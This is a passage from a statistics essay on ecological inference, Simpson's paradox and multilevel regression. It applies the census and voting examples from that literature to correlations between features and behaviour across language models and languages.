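|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, all three correlations have the same sign, but the correlation across divisions is more than four times the correlation across individuals. About 16 per cent of Black people and 3 per cent of white people were illiterate. Despite this gap, race was a poor guide to whether a given person could read, because most people in both groups could. Averaging by division removes nearly all of this variation between individuals. No division had an illiteracy rate above 10 per cent and the national rate was 4 per cent, so differences between divisions can account for at most about 6 per cent of the variance in who was illiterate.

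For birthplace, the correlation with illiteracy changes sign between individuals and places. About 10 per cent of immigrants were illiterate, against 3 per cent of people born in the country, yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and they corrected the state correlation from −0.53 to −0.46. The correction doesn't affect his argument.

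The percentages of a region's population that have each of two traits don't show how many people have both. In New England, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, and 4,000 people were both. The regional percentages would have been the same if the overlap had been zero or all 76,000. One set of regional percentages is therefore compatible with many different relationships between the traits among individuals, although the percentages sometimes narrow the range.

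Robinson also gave the formula derived above, solved for the ecological correlation:

r_between = (r − √((1−η_x²)(1−η_y²))·r_within) / (η_x·η_y).

Robinson used it to explain why ecological correlations tend to be high. The two weights in the original formula never add up to more than 1. So if the correlation over all persons is positive and the correlation within areas is no larger, the correlation between areas must be at least as large as the one over all persons. Robinson thought the correlation within areas was usually no larger, because people in the same area resemble one another and correlations are rarely higher in such uniform groups. But the correlation within groups can be larger, as in the invented data of Bakdash and Marusich, where it was much higher within persons than between them.

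The formula also helped Robinson explain why both sets of correlations grew stronger from states to divisions. Merging small areas into larger ones makes each area more mixed, which raises the correlation within areas and lowers the η values. The first change pushes the ecological correlation towards zero, and the second pushes it away from zero. Robinson judged the second effect to be considerably larger. Researchers studying neural networks must also choose whether to compare checkpoints, models or whole families, and the between-group correlation may be different for each.

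Robinson treated the correlation across persons as the true one, but it too is pooled over states, so it mixes relationships within states with differences between them. For birthplace, the between-division part is negative, so the average correlation within divisions must be higher than the total of 0.118. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the census using a regression with separate terms for persons and states. The personal associations between illiteracy and race or birthplace became considerably weaker once the regression allowed for differences between states. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not explain how much they differed in illiteracy, whereas state laws that segregated schools had strong effects, most of all on Black residents. So the state-level figures reflected a cause that operated on whole states and could not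 be identified from a correlation across persons.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup, or when an association appears in the subgroups but not in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the numbers that Edward Simpson used in 1951. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated patients. Among men, however, 61 per cent recovered with the treatment and 57 per cent without it, and among women 44 per cent and 40 per cent. The treatment looks useless overall because women recovered less often than men and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

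In the variety that matters most for comparing models, two quantities are related in the whole population but unrelated in every group. The encyclopedia describes this as typical of a common cause. People who sleep in their clothes often wake up with a headache, but among people who drank the same amount the night before, those who slept in their clothes are no more likely to have one. The invented developer's four models fit this pattern, with safety training rather than alcohol as the common cause.

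A reversal can occur only if the models differ in their averages of both x and y. If every model has the same average feature strength, η_x is zero and the between-model term disappears from the formula. A researcher with prompt-level data can make these averages equal by subtracting each model's average from its feature scores. The pooled correlation is then √(1−η_y²) times the within-model correlation, so it has the right sign but is somewhat too close to zero.

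The ecological fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, while Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy* (2025), a guide for researchers who measure the same people many times, describes the fallacy as a mismatch between the kind of data someone has and the conclusion they draw, such as inferring what happens within a person from results about a population. Someone would also commit it if they saw that states with more immigrants have higher literacy and concluded that immigrants read better than other people.

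The fallacy and the paradox also involve different pairs of correlations. In Simpson's paradox, the pooled correlation reverses the within-group ones, whereas the ecological fallacy usually involves mistaking the between-group correlation for the within-group one. Either can occur without the other. When the averages of models A, B and C are only 0.5 apart, the pooled correlation is −0.6 and the within-model correlation is −1, so there is no paradox. But the three averages correlate perfectly, and anyone who concluded from them alone that the feature goes with more of the behaviour inside a model would be committing the ecological fallacy. The fallacy can also be about size when every correlation has the same sign. An example would be taking Robinson's 0.946 as the strength of the link between race and illiteracy among individuals.

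It is hard to say how often reversals happen. Pavlides and Perlman generated random tables for two groups and found a full reversal in 1.67 per cent of them. Kievit and colleagues find that rate concerning because researchers report reversals far less often, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same simulations to suggest that reversals should be infrequent. Neither interpretation applies easily to neural networks, because the simulation sampled evenly from all possible tables, whereas models and languages often differ systematically in both feature and behaviour, as the three models trained on African languages did in the study by Idris and colleagues.

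### Confidence and written reasoning in eight languages

Two studies from 2026 pooled data over languages and measured how much the results differ between levels. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined how much language models depend on the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers gave four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. After each model wrote its reasoning and answer, another model replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, and the researchers measured how far the log probability of the original answer fell. A larger fall means the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

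On questions that mainly test knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, models were less confident and relied more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. Across the eight language averages, the correlation between confidence in the final answer and reliance on the reasoning was −0.97. Within languages, the average correlation was −0.01. A model's lower average confidence in Yoruba than in English therefore helps predict that it will rely more on its reasoning in Yoruba, but differences in confidence between individual Yoruba answers don't help predict how much each one relies on the reasoning.

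This setting was the most favourable for a between-language correlation, because the researchers chose the case where confidence accounted for most of the effect of language resources. They then repeated the comparison for all 216 combinations of three measures of reliance, four ways of damaging the reasoning, nine measures of confidence and two types of question. The average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. The absolute within-language correlation was below 0.1 in 164 combinations. The two correlations differed in sign in 93 combinations, mostly because the within-language correlation was too close to zero for its sign to mean much.

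The contrast between 0.47 and 0.06 looks larger than it is, because chance produces large correlations among eight points. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, eight pairs of values have an average absolute correlation of 0.31. Within a language there are hundreds or thousands of answers, so the chance level is close to zero. The typical between-language correlation was only moderately above the chance level for eight points, although chance is a poor explanation for the −0.97.

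In another part of the study, the researchers estimated how reliance changes with a language's resource level, the logarithm of its number of tokens in a large web corpus. Every answer in a language has the same resource level, so thousands of answers still provide only eight values. To account for this, the researchers reassigned the eight resource levels to the eight languages in all 8! = 40,320 possible orders and recalculated the slope each time. The p-value is the share of orders with a slope at least as extreme as the real one. With the one-word mistakes, reliance on knowledge questions fell by 0.16 for each tenfold increase in text, and this slope was significant at the 5 per cent level. The test applied to the slopes for resource level, so it gives no p-value for the −0.97.

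Resck and colleagues call their finding a Simpson's paradox, although they compare the within-group correlation with the between-group one rather than the pooled one. The pooled correlation could still be small. If languages accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in each quantity, a between-language correlation of −0.97 would contribute only about −0.05 to the pooled correlation.

They argue that the pattern is not contradictory, because a cause that acts on whole languages should produce it. They suggest that this cause is a lack of knowledge. A model that learned few facts in Yoruba can't recall the answers, so it is less confident and relies more on its reasoning. This raises reliance across the language as a whole without linking confidence to reliance from one answer to the next. This is the common-cause diagram with languages as the groups, and it explains why a measure of confidence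 could absorb 87 per cent of the effect of resource level in a regression and still be useless for predicting reliance within any language.

The argument has a gap, however. Models lack some facts in every language, including English, so missing knowledge should also vary from question to question. The researchers found that the one-word mistake moved the answer's probability for 4 per cent of knowledge questions in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba, and they take this as a sign that missing knowledge determines which answers need the reasoning. If so, the model should also rely more on its reasoning for questions whose answers it can't recall within a single language. Confidence in the final answer may fail to identify those questions. The model reports it after reasoning, when it can be as high for an answer the model worked out as for one it remembered, and 93 per cent of English answers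 had a probability above 0.99. A measure that varies so little is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything within a language, even if the underlying relationship is real.

The within-language correlation may also hide other relationships. As the study describes the calculation, it subtracts each language's average but not each model's, so it still pools the answers of four models within each language.

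### Inflated and hidden correlations in 15 languages

Ogunade shows that pooling can hide a relationship as well as exaggerate one. Ogunade tested whether a model's activations show which questions should go to a more expensive model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each example, the benefit of switching was the expensive model's probability for the correct label minus the cheap model's. Ogunade then correlated this benefit with statistics computed from activations, both across all 15 African languages together and within each language.

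The table below gives results for two statistics from different layers of one multilingual model. Languages accounted for 12.6 per cent of the variance in the benefit, and the last two columns use this figure to calculate the weights in the formula for pooled correlations.

| Statistic | η² | Pooled correlation | Within-language correlation | Weight of between-language part | Weight of within-language part |
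|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion | 0.757 | 0.296 | 0.061 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Effective rank | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

For angular dispersion, the spread of a text's token activations, the pooled correlation with benefit is 0.296. The within-language correlation contributes about 0.46 × 0.061 = 0.03 of this. The other 0.27 must come from differences between languages, which would require a between-language correlation of about 0.87. The pooled correlation therefore mostly reflects that some languages have both a higher average dispersion and a higher average benefit, and it is very little help in predicting which texts in a language would benefit.

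Effective rank is the number of dimensions that the activations fill. Its within-language correlation is weak (−0.127), but it had the same sign in 12 of the 15 languages and held up when Ogunade left out any one language or three quarters of the data. Anyone who screened the two statistics by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, although the evidence within languages favours effective rank.

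The η² values explain the inflation better than the hiding. With an η² of 0.04, the within-language part should contribute about −0.12. The between-language part can add at most 0.07, even if the languages' averages line up perfectly, so the pooled correlation should be −0.045 or lower, but Ogunade reports −0.009. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations of the same two variables. Ogunade's are rank correlations, calculated after adjusting for the cheap model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the tokenizer splits its words. The within-language analysis made this adjustment separately in each language, while the pooled analysis made it across all languages together. Tokenizers split some languages much more finely than others, so the pooled adjustment probably also mixed the two levels and may have hidden part of the relationship.

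Ogunade also tested whether η² predicts how much pooling inflates a correlation. Across 27 statistics, from three layers of each of three models, the rank correlation between η² and the inflation was 0.415, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737. The relationship was strong in one model (0.917) and weak in the other two (0.133 in both), so Ogunade withdrew the claim. The formula gives a reason to expect this failure, because a high η² for the feature gives the between-group part a large weight only if the behaviour also varies between groups, and even a large weight does not inflate the correlation if the group averages are uncorrelated. Ogunade recommends reporting η² next to any correlation pooled over languages, but readers would also need the η² of the behaviour and the correlations within and between groups to work out where the pooled correlation comes from.

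## When group averages reveal what happens inside the groups

Ogunade had scores for every text and could therefore calculate correlations within each language. If a study publishes only one feature average and one behaviour rate per model, its readers can't do the equivalent, like a political scientist who has district results but no individual ballots. Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, describes the missing information as the joint distribution within each group, which here is how often the feature and the behaviour occur on the same prompt. Ecological inference is a way to estimate this from the averages, but it can succeed only under conditions that the averages can't confirm.

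### Firebaugh's rule

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh stated the basic condition in 1978. Suppose that behaviour on a prompt depends on that prompt's feature strength and also on the model's average feature strength:

behaviour = a + b1 × (prompt's feature strength) + b2 × (model's average feature strength) + noise.

Within one model the average is constant, so the within-model slope is b1. Now average both sides over all of a model's prompts. The prompt's feature strength becomes the model's average, and the two terms merge:

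average behaviour = a + (b1 + b2) × (model's average feature strength) + average noise.

The slope through the model averages is therefore b1 + b2. It equals the within-model slope only if b2 = 0, meaning that a model's average adds no information about behaviour on a prompt once we know the prompt's own score. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, behaviour fell by one point per unit of the feature within each model and rose by one point per unit between models, so b1 was −1 and b2 was 2. For the invented developer's four models, b1 was zero and b2 was 10 percentage points.

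Statisticians call b2 the contextual effect, because in social science a group's average can influence its members. For example, Morgenstern notes that living in a poor area might raise a person's risk of disease whatever their own income. A language model usually processes each prompt separately, so its average over a test set can't influence its answer to any one prompt. In comparisons of models, b2 reflects other differences between the models that correlate with the average.

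For b2 to be zero, a prompt that scores 3 must lead to the same amount of behaviour, on average, whether the model's average score is low or high. This is most plausible when the groups share their weights, as when a researcher runs one model under several system prompts and treats each system prompt as a group. Even then, the system prompts would have to affect behaviour only through the feature. b2 could also be zero for copies of one model if further training had changed only the layers that compute the feature, and not the layers that turn it into an answer.

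The assumption that b2 is zero is much less plausible for models from different developers. Two towns can have different averages just because different people live in them, but when every model receives the same prompts, the averages can differ only because the networks or the measurements differ. Any training that raised a model's average may also have changed how the model responds to the feature, along with everything else about the model. A mismatch in measurement scales can also make b2 non-zero, because it shifts a model's average without changing its behaviour.

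A regression on averages estimates only the sum of b1 and b2, so a slope of 5 could mean that b1 is 5 and b2 is 0, or the reverse. Adding more models would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't separate b1 from b2. Checking Firebaugh's condition requires prompt-level data, and a researcher who has that data can calculate the within-model slope directly.

### Goodman's regression

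The statistician Leo Goodman had approached the same problem in 1953, using yes-or-no quantities such as whether a voter is Black and whether they voted Democratic. To apply his method here, we can call a feature active on a prompt when its strength exceeds some threshold. For each model, let p be the share of prompts on which the feature is active and q the share on which the behaviour occurs. Let r₁ be the behaviour rate on prompts where the feature is active, and r₀ the rate where it is inactive. Then

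q = r₁p + r₀(1 − p).

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) calls this the accounting identity. It is true by definition, since it only adds up the two kinds of prompt. Each model for which a study publishes p and q adds one equation and two unknowns.

Goodman's constancy assumption is that r₁ and r₀ are the same in every group, which removes the surplus unknowns. If q is plotted against p, all the models then lie on a straight line, with q = r₀ at p = 0 and q = r₁ at p = 1. Suppose that a feature is active on 20 per cent of prompts in one model and 60 per cent in another, and that the behaviour rates are 26 and 38 per cent. The line rises 12 points as p rises 40 points, so extending it to p = 0 and p = 1 gives r₀ = 20% and r₁ = 50%. Under constancy, the behaviour rate within each model is therefore 30 percentage points higher on prompts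 where the feature is active than on prompts where it is not.

Goodman warned that this kind of regression can support conclusions about individuals only "in very special circumstances" (quoted in Cho and Manski, 2008, *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*). It nevertheless became the standard tool of expert witnesses in American voting-rights cases after the Supreme Court endorsed it in 1986. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, suggests calling it "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met".

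The rates r₁ and r₀ are not exactly constant across groups. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if they were, every group would lie exactly on the line and data from two groups would determine both rates, but real data always scatter. The regression also works under a weaker condition, which Kuriwaki and McCartan state precisely. The rates may vary from group to group, as long as their expected values don't depend on p or on the size of the group. Group size doesn't matter when every model answers the same number of prompts. The condition then requires that models in which the feature is active more often don't, on average, respond to it differently or have a different rate of the behaviour without it.

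The 1968 American presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate, shows what happens when this fails. Wallace got fewer votes in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, as one would expect, but in North Carolina he got more votes in such counties. Goodman's regression would imply that Black voters in North Carolina preferred him. Yet in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3 per cent of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. His support among white voters in North Carolina was higher where more Black people lived. In the notation above, with p as the Black share of voters, r₀ rose with p by enough to reverse the slope.

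Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be fragile, because it usually depends on extending a line well beyond the data. If a feature is active on between 5 and 15 per cent of prompts in every model studied, the estimate of r₁ is the height of the line at 100 per cent. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the true rate was about 51 per cent, and the regression estimated it almost exactly. When they added one precinct with a very different composition and different voting, the true rate rose only to 53 per cent, but the estimate was wrong by more than 40 percentage points. Studies that compare models often include fewer than 20 models, so one unusual model could cause a similar error.

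Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend controlling for whatever makes the rates vary with p. The condition then has to hold only among similar groups, and the regression must let r₁ and r₀ each depend on the control variables. They also point out that a sensible control for the Wallace vote, the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860, predicts the modern Black share so well that little variation would remain to estimate a slope.

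### What the averages guarantee

In the same year as Goodman's article, Duncan and Davis showed how much the averages establish without any assumption. Let s be the share of a model's prompts on which the feature is active and the behaviour also occurs. It can't exceed p or q, and it can't be negative. There is one more limit. The behaviour occurs without the feature on a share q − s of the prompts, and this can't exceed 1 − p, the share on which the feature is inactive. So s is at least p + q − 1. Dividing these limits by p gives the possible range of r₁:

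max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ r₁ ≤ min(1, q/p).

Suppose the feature is active on 60 per cent of prompts and the behaviour occurs on 70 per cent. The feature is inactive on only 40 per cent of prompts, so the two must coincide on at least 30 per cent. That is half of the prompts on which the feature is active, so r₁ is between 50 and 100 per cent. If the figures are instead 20 and 30 per cent, r₁ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because the behaviour might never occur when the feature is active, or might occur every time.

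The same reasoning gives limits for r₀ and for the difference between the two rates.

| Feature active | Behaviour occurs | Rate when active (r₁) | Rate when inactive (r₀) | Difference (r₁ − r₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 50% to 100% | 25% to 100% | −50 to +75 points |
| 20% | 30% | 0% to 100% | 12.5% to 37.5% | −37.5 to +87.5 points |

The limits in the first row don't settle whether the behaviour is more common when the feature is active, even though they look informative for r₁. No pair of averages can settle that, unless the feature or the behaviour is always present or always absent. If the two are unrelated, they occur together on a share p × q of prompts, which always lies within the limits. (It is at least p + q − 1 because (1 − p)(1 − q) can't be negative.) In the first row, the behaviour could occur on 70 per cent of active prompts and 70 per cent of inactive ones. This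 is true of each model separately, so averages from any number of models are compatible with no relationship inside any of them. A claim about the relationship within a model therefore always needs either prompt-level data or an assumption.

The bounds are more useful for showing that a rate is low or high. Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of about 410,000 women, 27,601 were not white and 33,674 worked in domestic service. The share of non-white women in domestic service could have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent, but the share of white women had to be between 1.6 and 8.8 per cent. Bounds are narrow for large groups and for rare or near-universal outcomes. For example, only 6.10 per cent of Olmo3-32B's answers showed test awareness. If a feature were active on half of the model's answers, at most 12.2 per cent of that half could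 show awareness, so the feature would be a poor indicator of awareness however strongly the two correlated across models.

A reader needs p to calculate these bounds, and an average projection doesn't provide it. Two models with the same average can have very different shares of prompts above a threshold.

### King's method and its critics

The political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model of how the groups resemble one another. In the example with 60 and 70 per cent, the accounting identity is 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₀ = 0.7. If we plot r₁ on one axis and r₀ on the other, the pairs that satisfy this equation form a line segment whose ends give the Duncan–Davis bounds. Each group has its own segment, which contains the group's true pair of rates.

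King's basic method assumes that the true pairs all come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 100 per cent. It fits the distribution that makes the observed averages most probable. If many segments pass close to the point where r₁ is 80 per cent and r₀ is 55 per cent, the distribution will tend to centre there. The method then estimates where each group's true pair lies on its segment. In this example, the segment passes through that point, so the estimate would be close to it.

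Unlike Goodman's regression, King's method gives a separate estimate for every group, with a range of uncertainty, and keeps each estimate within its bounds. Goodman's regression can give impossible answers. When King applied it to voter turnout in New Jersey, its estimate for white residents was five standard deviations above the highest value the bounds allowed. Shalizi, in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a favourable review of King's book, reports that in tests on data with known answers, the true values for about 80 per cent of districts fell within the 80 per cent intervals from King's method.

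King's method still needs an assumption to choose a point on each segment. The basic version assumes that the rates are unrelated to p, much as Goodman's regression does. An extended version lets them vary with p, but Cho, in *Iff the Assumption Fits*, finds that it is difficult to apply properly in most cases. Cho and Manski also cite simulations in which King's method and ordinary regression gave nearly identical estimates in the vast majority of cases. McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, argues that the method may improve estimates for single precincts but is unlikely to improve the overall estimate, which is what most users want.

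The statistician David Freedman and colleagues made the best-known criticism of King's method. They compared it with a deliberately crude rival, the neighbourhood model, which assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to how people vote within a precinct. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009), a review first published in 1998, illustrates the model with a precinct of 100 Hispanic and 400 non-Hispanic voters in which a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. The model assigns 18 of these to Hispanic voters, because they are a fifth of the electorate. The bounds allow any number from 0 to 90. In data where the researchers knew the true figures, King's estimates were far off, his diagnostic checks were unreliable, and the neighbourhood model was more accurate.

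The neighbourhood model also illustrates Firebaugh's problem. In its linear form, it sets b1 to zero and attributes the whole slope to b2, while Goodman's regression does the opposite. King acknowledges that both lead to the same regression with identical coefficients, so a regression on averages can't distinguish them. In the example with behaviour rates of 26 and 38 per cent, both reproduce the published averages exactly. Under Goodman's assumption, the rate in each model is 50 per cent with the feature and 20 per cent without it. Under the neighbourhood model, the rate is 26 per cent in one model and 38 per cent in the other, whether or not the feature is present.

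King argued that the bounds and the pattern of scatter contain information that such regressions don't use. He also rejected the neighbourhood model because it can't generally remain true when officials redraw precinct boundaries, and because decades of surveys show that racial groups vote differently. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King replied that his critics had misunderstood his approach and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. According to McCue, the critics answered that King had refused first. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), Freedman, Klein and colleagues accept that the method works when its assumptions hold, but maintain that its diagnostics can't distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

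More recent tests support the critics' doubts about reliability, though they don't show that the neighbourhood model is right. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on election data for which they knew the true individual-level results. All the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people split their votes between parties. They exaggerated the racial differences partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods, who had the most influence on the estimates, were not typical of Black voters overall.

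King's objections to the neighbourhood model are much weaker when the groups are neural networks. The boundary between two models can't be redrawn for administrative convenience. We also lack decades of independent evidence that a newly extracted direction matters within each model. The invented developer's models fit the neighbourhood model exactly, and Resck and colleagues' confidence and reliance scores come close to fitting it in real data.

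### How differences between groups distort the slope

Epidemiologists have studied why Firebaugh's condition fails, since they often have disease rates and average exposures for whole regions. One cause is that the rate of disease among unexposed people differs between groups. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, gives an example with two groups of 100 people. The exposure raises the risk of disease by 20 percentage points in both.

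| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Risk if unexposed | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Risk if exposed | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| Average risk | 28% | 72% | 50% |

Pooling everyone gives a difference of 28 points, which is 8 points too high. The line through the two group averages rises by 44 points as the exposed share rises by 20, which implies that exposure raises the risk by 220 points. That is impossible because risk cannot rise by more than 100 points, but a smaller error of the same kind would look like an ordinary result.

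The size of the error follows from the covariance split. Dividing the split by the total variance of x shows that the pooled slope is a weighted average of the between-group slope, with weight η_x², and the within-group slope, with weight 1 − η_x². Rearranging gives

between slope − within slope = (pooled slope − within slope) / η_x².

In Webster's example, only 4 per cent of the variance in exposure lies between the groups, so using the averages magnifies the error by a factor of 1/0.04 = 25, from 8 points to 200. This matters when researchers compare models whose average feature strengths are close together, because a small difference in some unrelated cause of the behaviour can then greatly change the slope of the fitted line. A wider range of averages reduces the magnification, but adding very different models to get it may also add more unrelated causes.

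The other cause is an effect whose size varies between groups. Greenland and Morgenstern (1989) show in *Ecological Bias, Confounding, and Effect Modification* that this can badly distort the averages even when group membership isn't a confounder. In every invented model below, the behaviour appears on 10 per cent of prompts when the feature is inactive and on a higher percentage when it is active.

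| Model | Feature active | Rate when inactive | Rate when active | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 20% | 16% |

In every model, the behaviour is more common when the feature is active, but models where the feature is active on more prompts have a lower average rate of the behaviour. If each model contributes the same number of prompts, the pooled data still have the right sign, since the behaviour occurs on 33 per cent of active prompts and 10 per cent of inactive ones. Goodman's regression would reverse the sign, estimating about 10 per cent for active prompts and 25 per cent for inactive ones. This pattern could arise if developers trained the models where the feature is most often active to respond to it less.

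Greenland and Morgenstern conclude that adjusting at the group level for the variables that cause the bias generally doesn't remove it. Kuriwaki and McCartan are more hopeful, but their solution requires control variables that account for the differences in both rates. Adding model size to a regression as one extra term wouldn't meet that requirement, because it would shift the line for larger models without letting its slope vary.

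Measurement errors also cause bias, and Webster notes that they affect group and individual studies differently. If a probe detects an active feature 80 per cent of the time and wrongly reports an inactive one 20 per cent of the time in every model, a 10-point rise in the true share of active prompts raises the measured share by only 6 points. If the behaviour is 30 points more common when the feature is active, the slope through the model averages will be 30/0.6 = 50 points. Within a model where the feature is active on half the prompts, the probe's mistakes mix active and inactive prompts and shrink the measured difference to 18 points. The probe therefore makes the between-model slope too steep and the within-model slope too shallow, even if b2 would be zero with a perfect probe.

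Firebaugh's equation also assumes a straight-line relationship. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when feature strength exceeds 5. A model that scores 4 on every prompt never shows the behaviour, while a model that scores 0 on half its prompts and 8 on the rest shows it half the time. Both models average 4, so no line through model averages can represent this rule, even if every model follows it.

### When the prompt-level data are available

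Census researchers and political scientists rely on these methods because privacy rules and the secret ballot prevent them from seeing individual records. Someone studying an open-weight model can usually run the prompts again and record the feature and the behaviour for each one. This takes computing time and requires the original prompts and grading method, but it replaces an untestable assumption with a measurement. Even a modest random sample of prompts from each model would give a direct estimate of the within-model slope.

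Ecological inference is therefore most relevant to closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read, and to published averages that nobody can reproduce. The bounds are the safest of its methods here, since they need no assumption about how models resemble one another. A developer that already reports how often a yes-or-no feature is active and how often the behaviour occurs could make the inference unnecessary by also reporting the share of prompts with both. These three numbers determine r₁ and r₀ exactly, without the developer having to release weights or prompts.

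## Estimating the two relationships separately with multilevel regression

A multilevel regression, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects regression, uses prompt-level data to estimate the slope within models and the slope through the model averages together, instead of calculating each separately. It also estimates how much the models differ from one another, which limits the precision of both estimates.

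### Building the regression

Let x_ij be the feature strength of model j on prompt i, and m_j that model's average over its prompts. The full regression is

logit P(behaviour) = a + b_W·(x_ij − m_j) + b_B·m_j + u_j + s_j·(x_ij − m_j) + v_i.

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)). The regression uses the logit because an answer usually either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and a straight line in P would eventually run below 0 or above 100 per cent. Probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent have logits of −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 10 per cent to 23 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

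We start with a regression that has only a constant and a single slope on x_ij. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, where behaviour is an amount and an ordinary regression is enough, this slope is 48/60 = 0.8. It describes neither the relationship within the models nor the one between them. Asparouhov and Muthén (2018) call such a slope an "uninterpretable blend" in *Centering Predictor and Mediator Variables in Multilevel and Time-Series Models*.

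We can estimate the two relationships separately by splitting each score into the model's average and the prompt's deviation from it, and giving each part its own slope. This is called centring on the group mean. The sums in the earlier table for the three models give a within-model slope of b_W = −6/6 = −1 and a between-model slope of b_B = 54/54 = 1. The contextual effect, b_B − b_W, is 2. We use b_W to test the within-model claim and b_B to make a forecast for a new model from its average feature strength.

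The model intercept u_j is how far model j lies above or below the line through the averages. Its standard deviation shows how far off a forecast is likely to be. If it is 0.5 and the line predicts a rate of 10 per cent, a new model could easily show the behaviour on anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent of prompts, even if we knew the line exactly.

The intercepts can also help test whether the feature explains why models differ. A researcher can fit the regression without b_B·m_j, then with it, and see how much the variance of the intercepts falls. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses this method to study why some models transfer mathematical skill between languages better than others. A large fall means that the feature predicts the differences between models, but it doesn't show that the feature explains them, because a common cause of the feature and the behaviour could produce the same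 result.

Leaving out the intercepts makes b_B look far more certain than it is, because the regression treats every answer as independent evidence about the line through the averages. If each model answers n prompts and a share ρ of the unexplained variance lies between models, the true variance of the estimate is about 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the reported one. With 1,000 prompts and a ρ of 0.03, the true variance is about 31 times the reported one, and the true standard error is between five and six times the reported one. Ogunade shows the same mistake in real data, where two models differed by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy over 15 languages. Resampling individual examples gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. Resampling whole languages first, and then examples within them, gave an interval of −3.5 to 8.3 points, which includes zero.

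The term s_j lets the within-model slope vary between models, so model j's slope is b_W + s_j. Leaving it out means assuming that the feature has the same relationship with behaviour in every model. Suppose ten models give 10,000 answers in total, half of which show the behaviour, and feature strength has a standard deviation of 1 within models. A regression with one common slope would give a standard error of about 0.02 for b_W. But if the models' true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for the average slope of models in general can't be below 0.5/√10 = 0.16, however many prompts each model answers.

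Researchers often omit varying slopes because they are hard to estimate. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) started with them and removed them until the fitting procedure converged, which left only varying intercepts. Its margin of error for the effect of distance between languages is therefore calculated as if that effect were the same for all models of the same size. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic marking of short answers, omitting the slopes could give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions, because some models were reliable on some questions and unreliable on others.

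The prompt effect v_i covers whatever makes prompt i more likely to produce the behaviour in all models. For example, any model will refuse requests for bomb-making instructions more often than requests for a recipe. When all models receive the same prompts, each answer belongs to both a model and a prompt, so the regression needs an effect for each. Statisticians call these crossed effects. Data on pupils in schools are nested instead, because each pupil usually belongs to only one school.

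Leaving out the prompt effect can make intervals too narrow or too wide. If a prompt that scores high in one model scores high in all of them, ten models' answers to it are not ten separate tests of b_W, and the interval for b_W will be too narrow. The interval for a difference between two models will be too wide, because both answered the same prompts and the regression ignores that the prompts' difficulty cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models on a question-answering benchmark and finds that including the questions' effects can change which claims about the models' ranking are justified.

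Several recent evaluations of language models use most of these terms. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which examines accuracy across languages, has intercepts for model families, languages and questions, and a slope for model size that varies by family. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which studies how grammatical generalisations carry over between languages, has an intercept for each test item and each of its 72 training runs. Neither needs the split into b_W and b_B for its main predictor, because model size and training conditions, unlike feature strength, don't vary from prompt to prompt.

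### Fixed effects, random effects and Mundlak's device

There are two ways to handle the model intercepts. With fixed effects, each model gets its own constant, with no restriction on its value. In the three-model example, this gives

- behaviour = 4 − x in model A,
- behaviour = 10 − x in model B,
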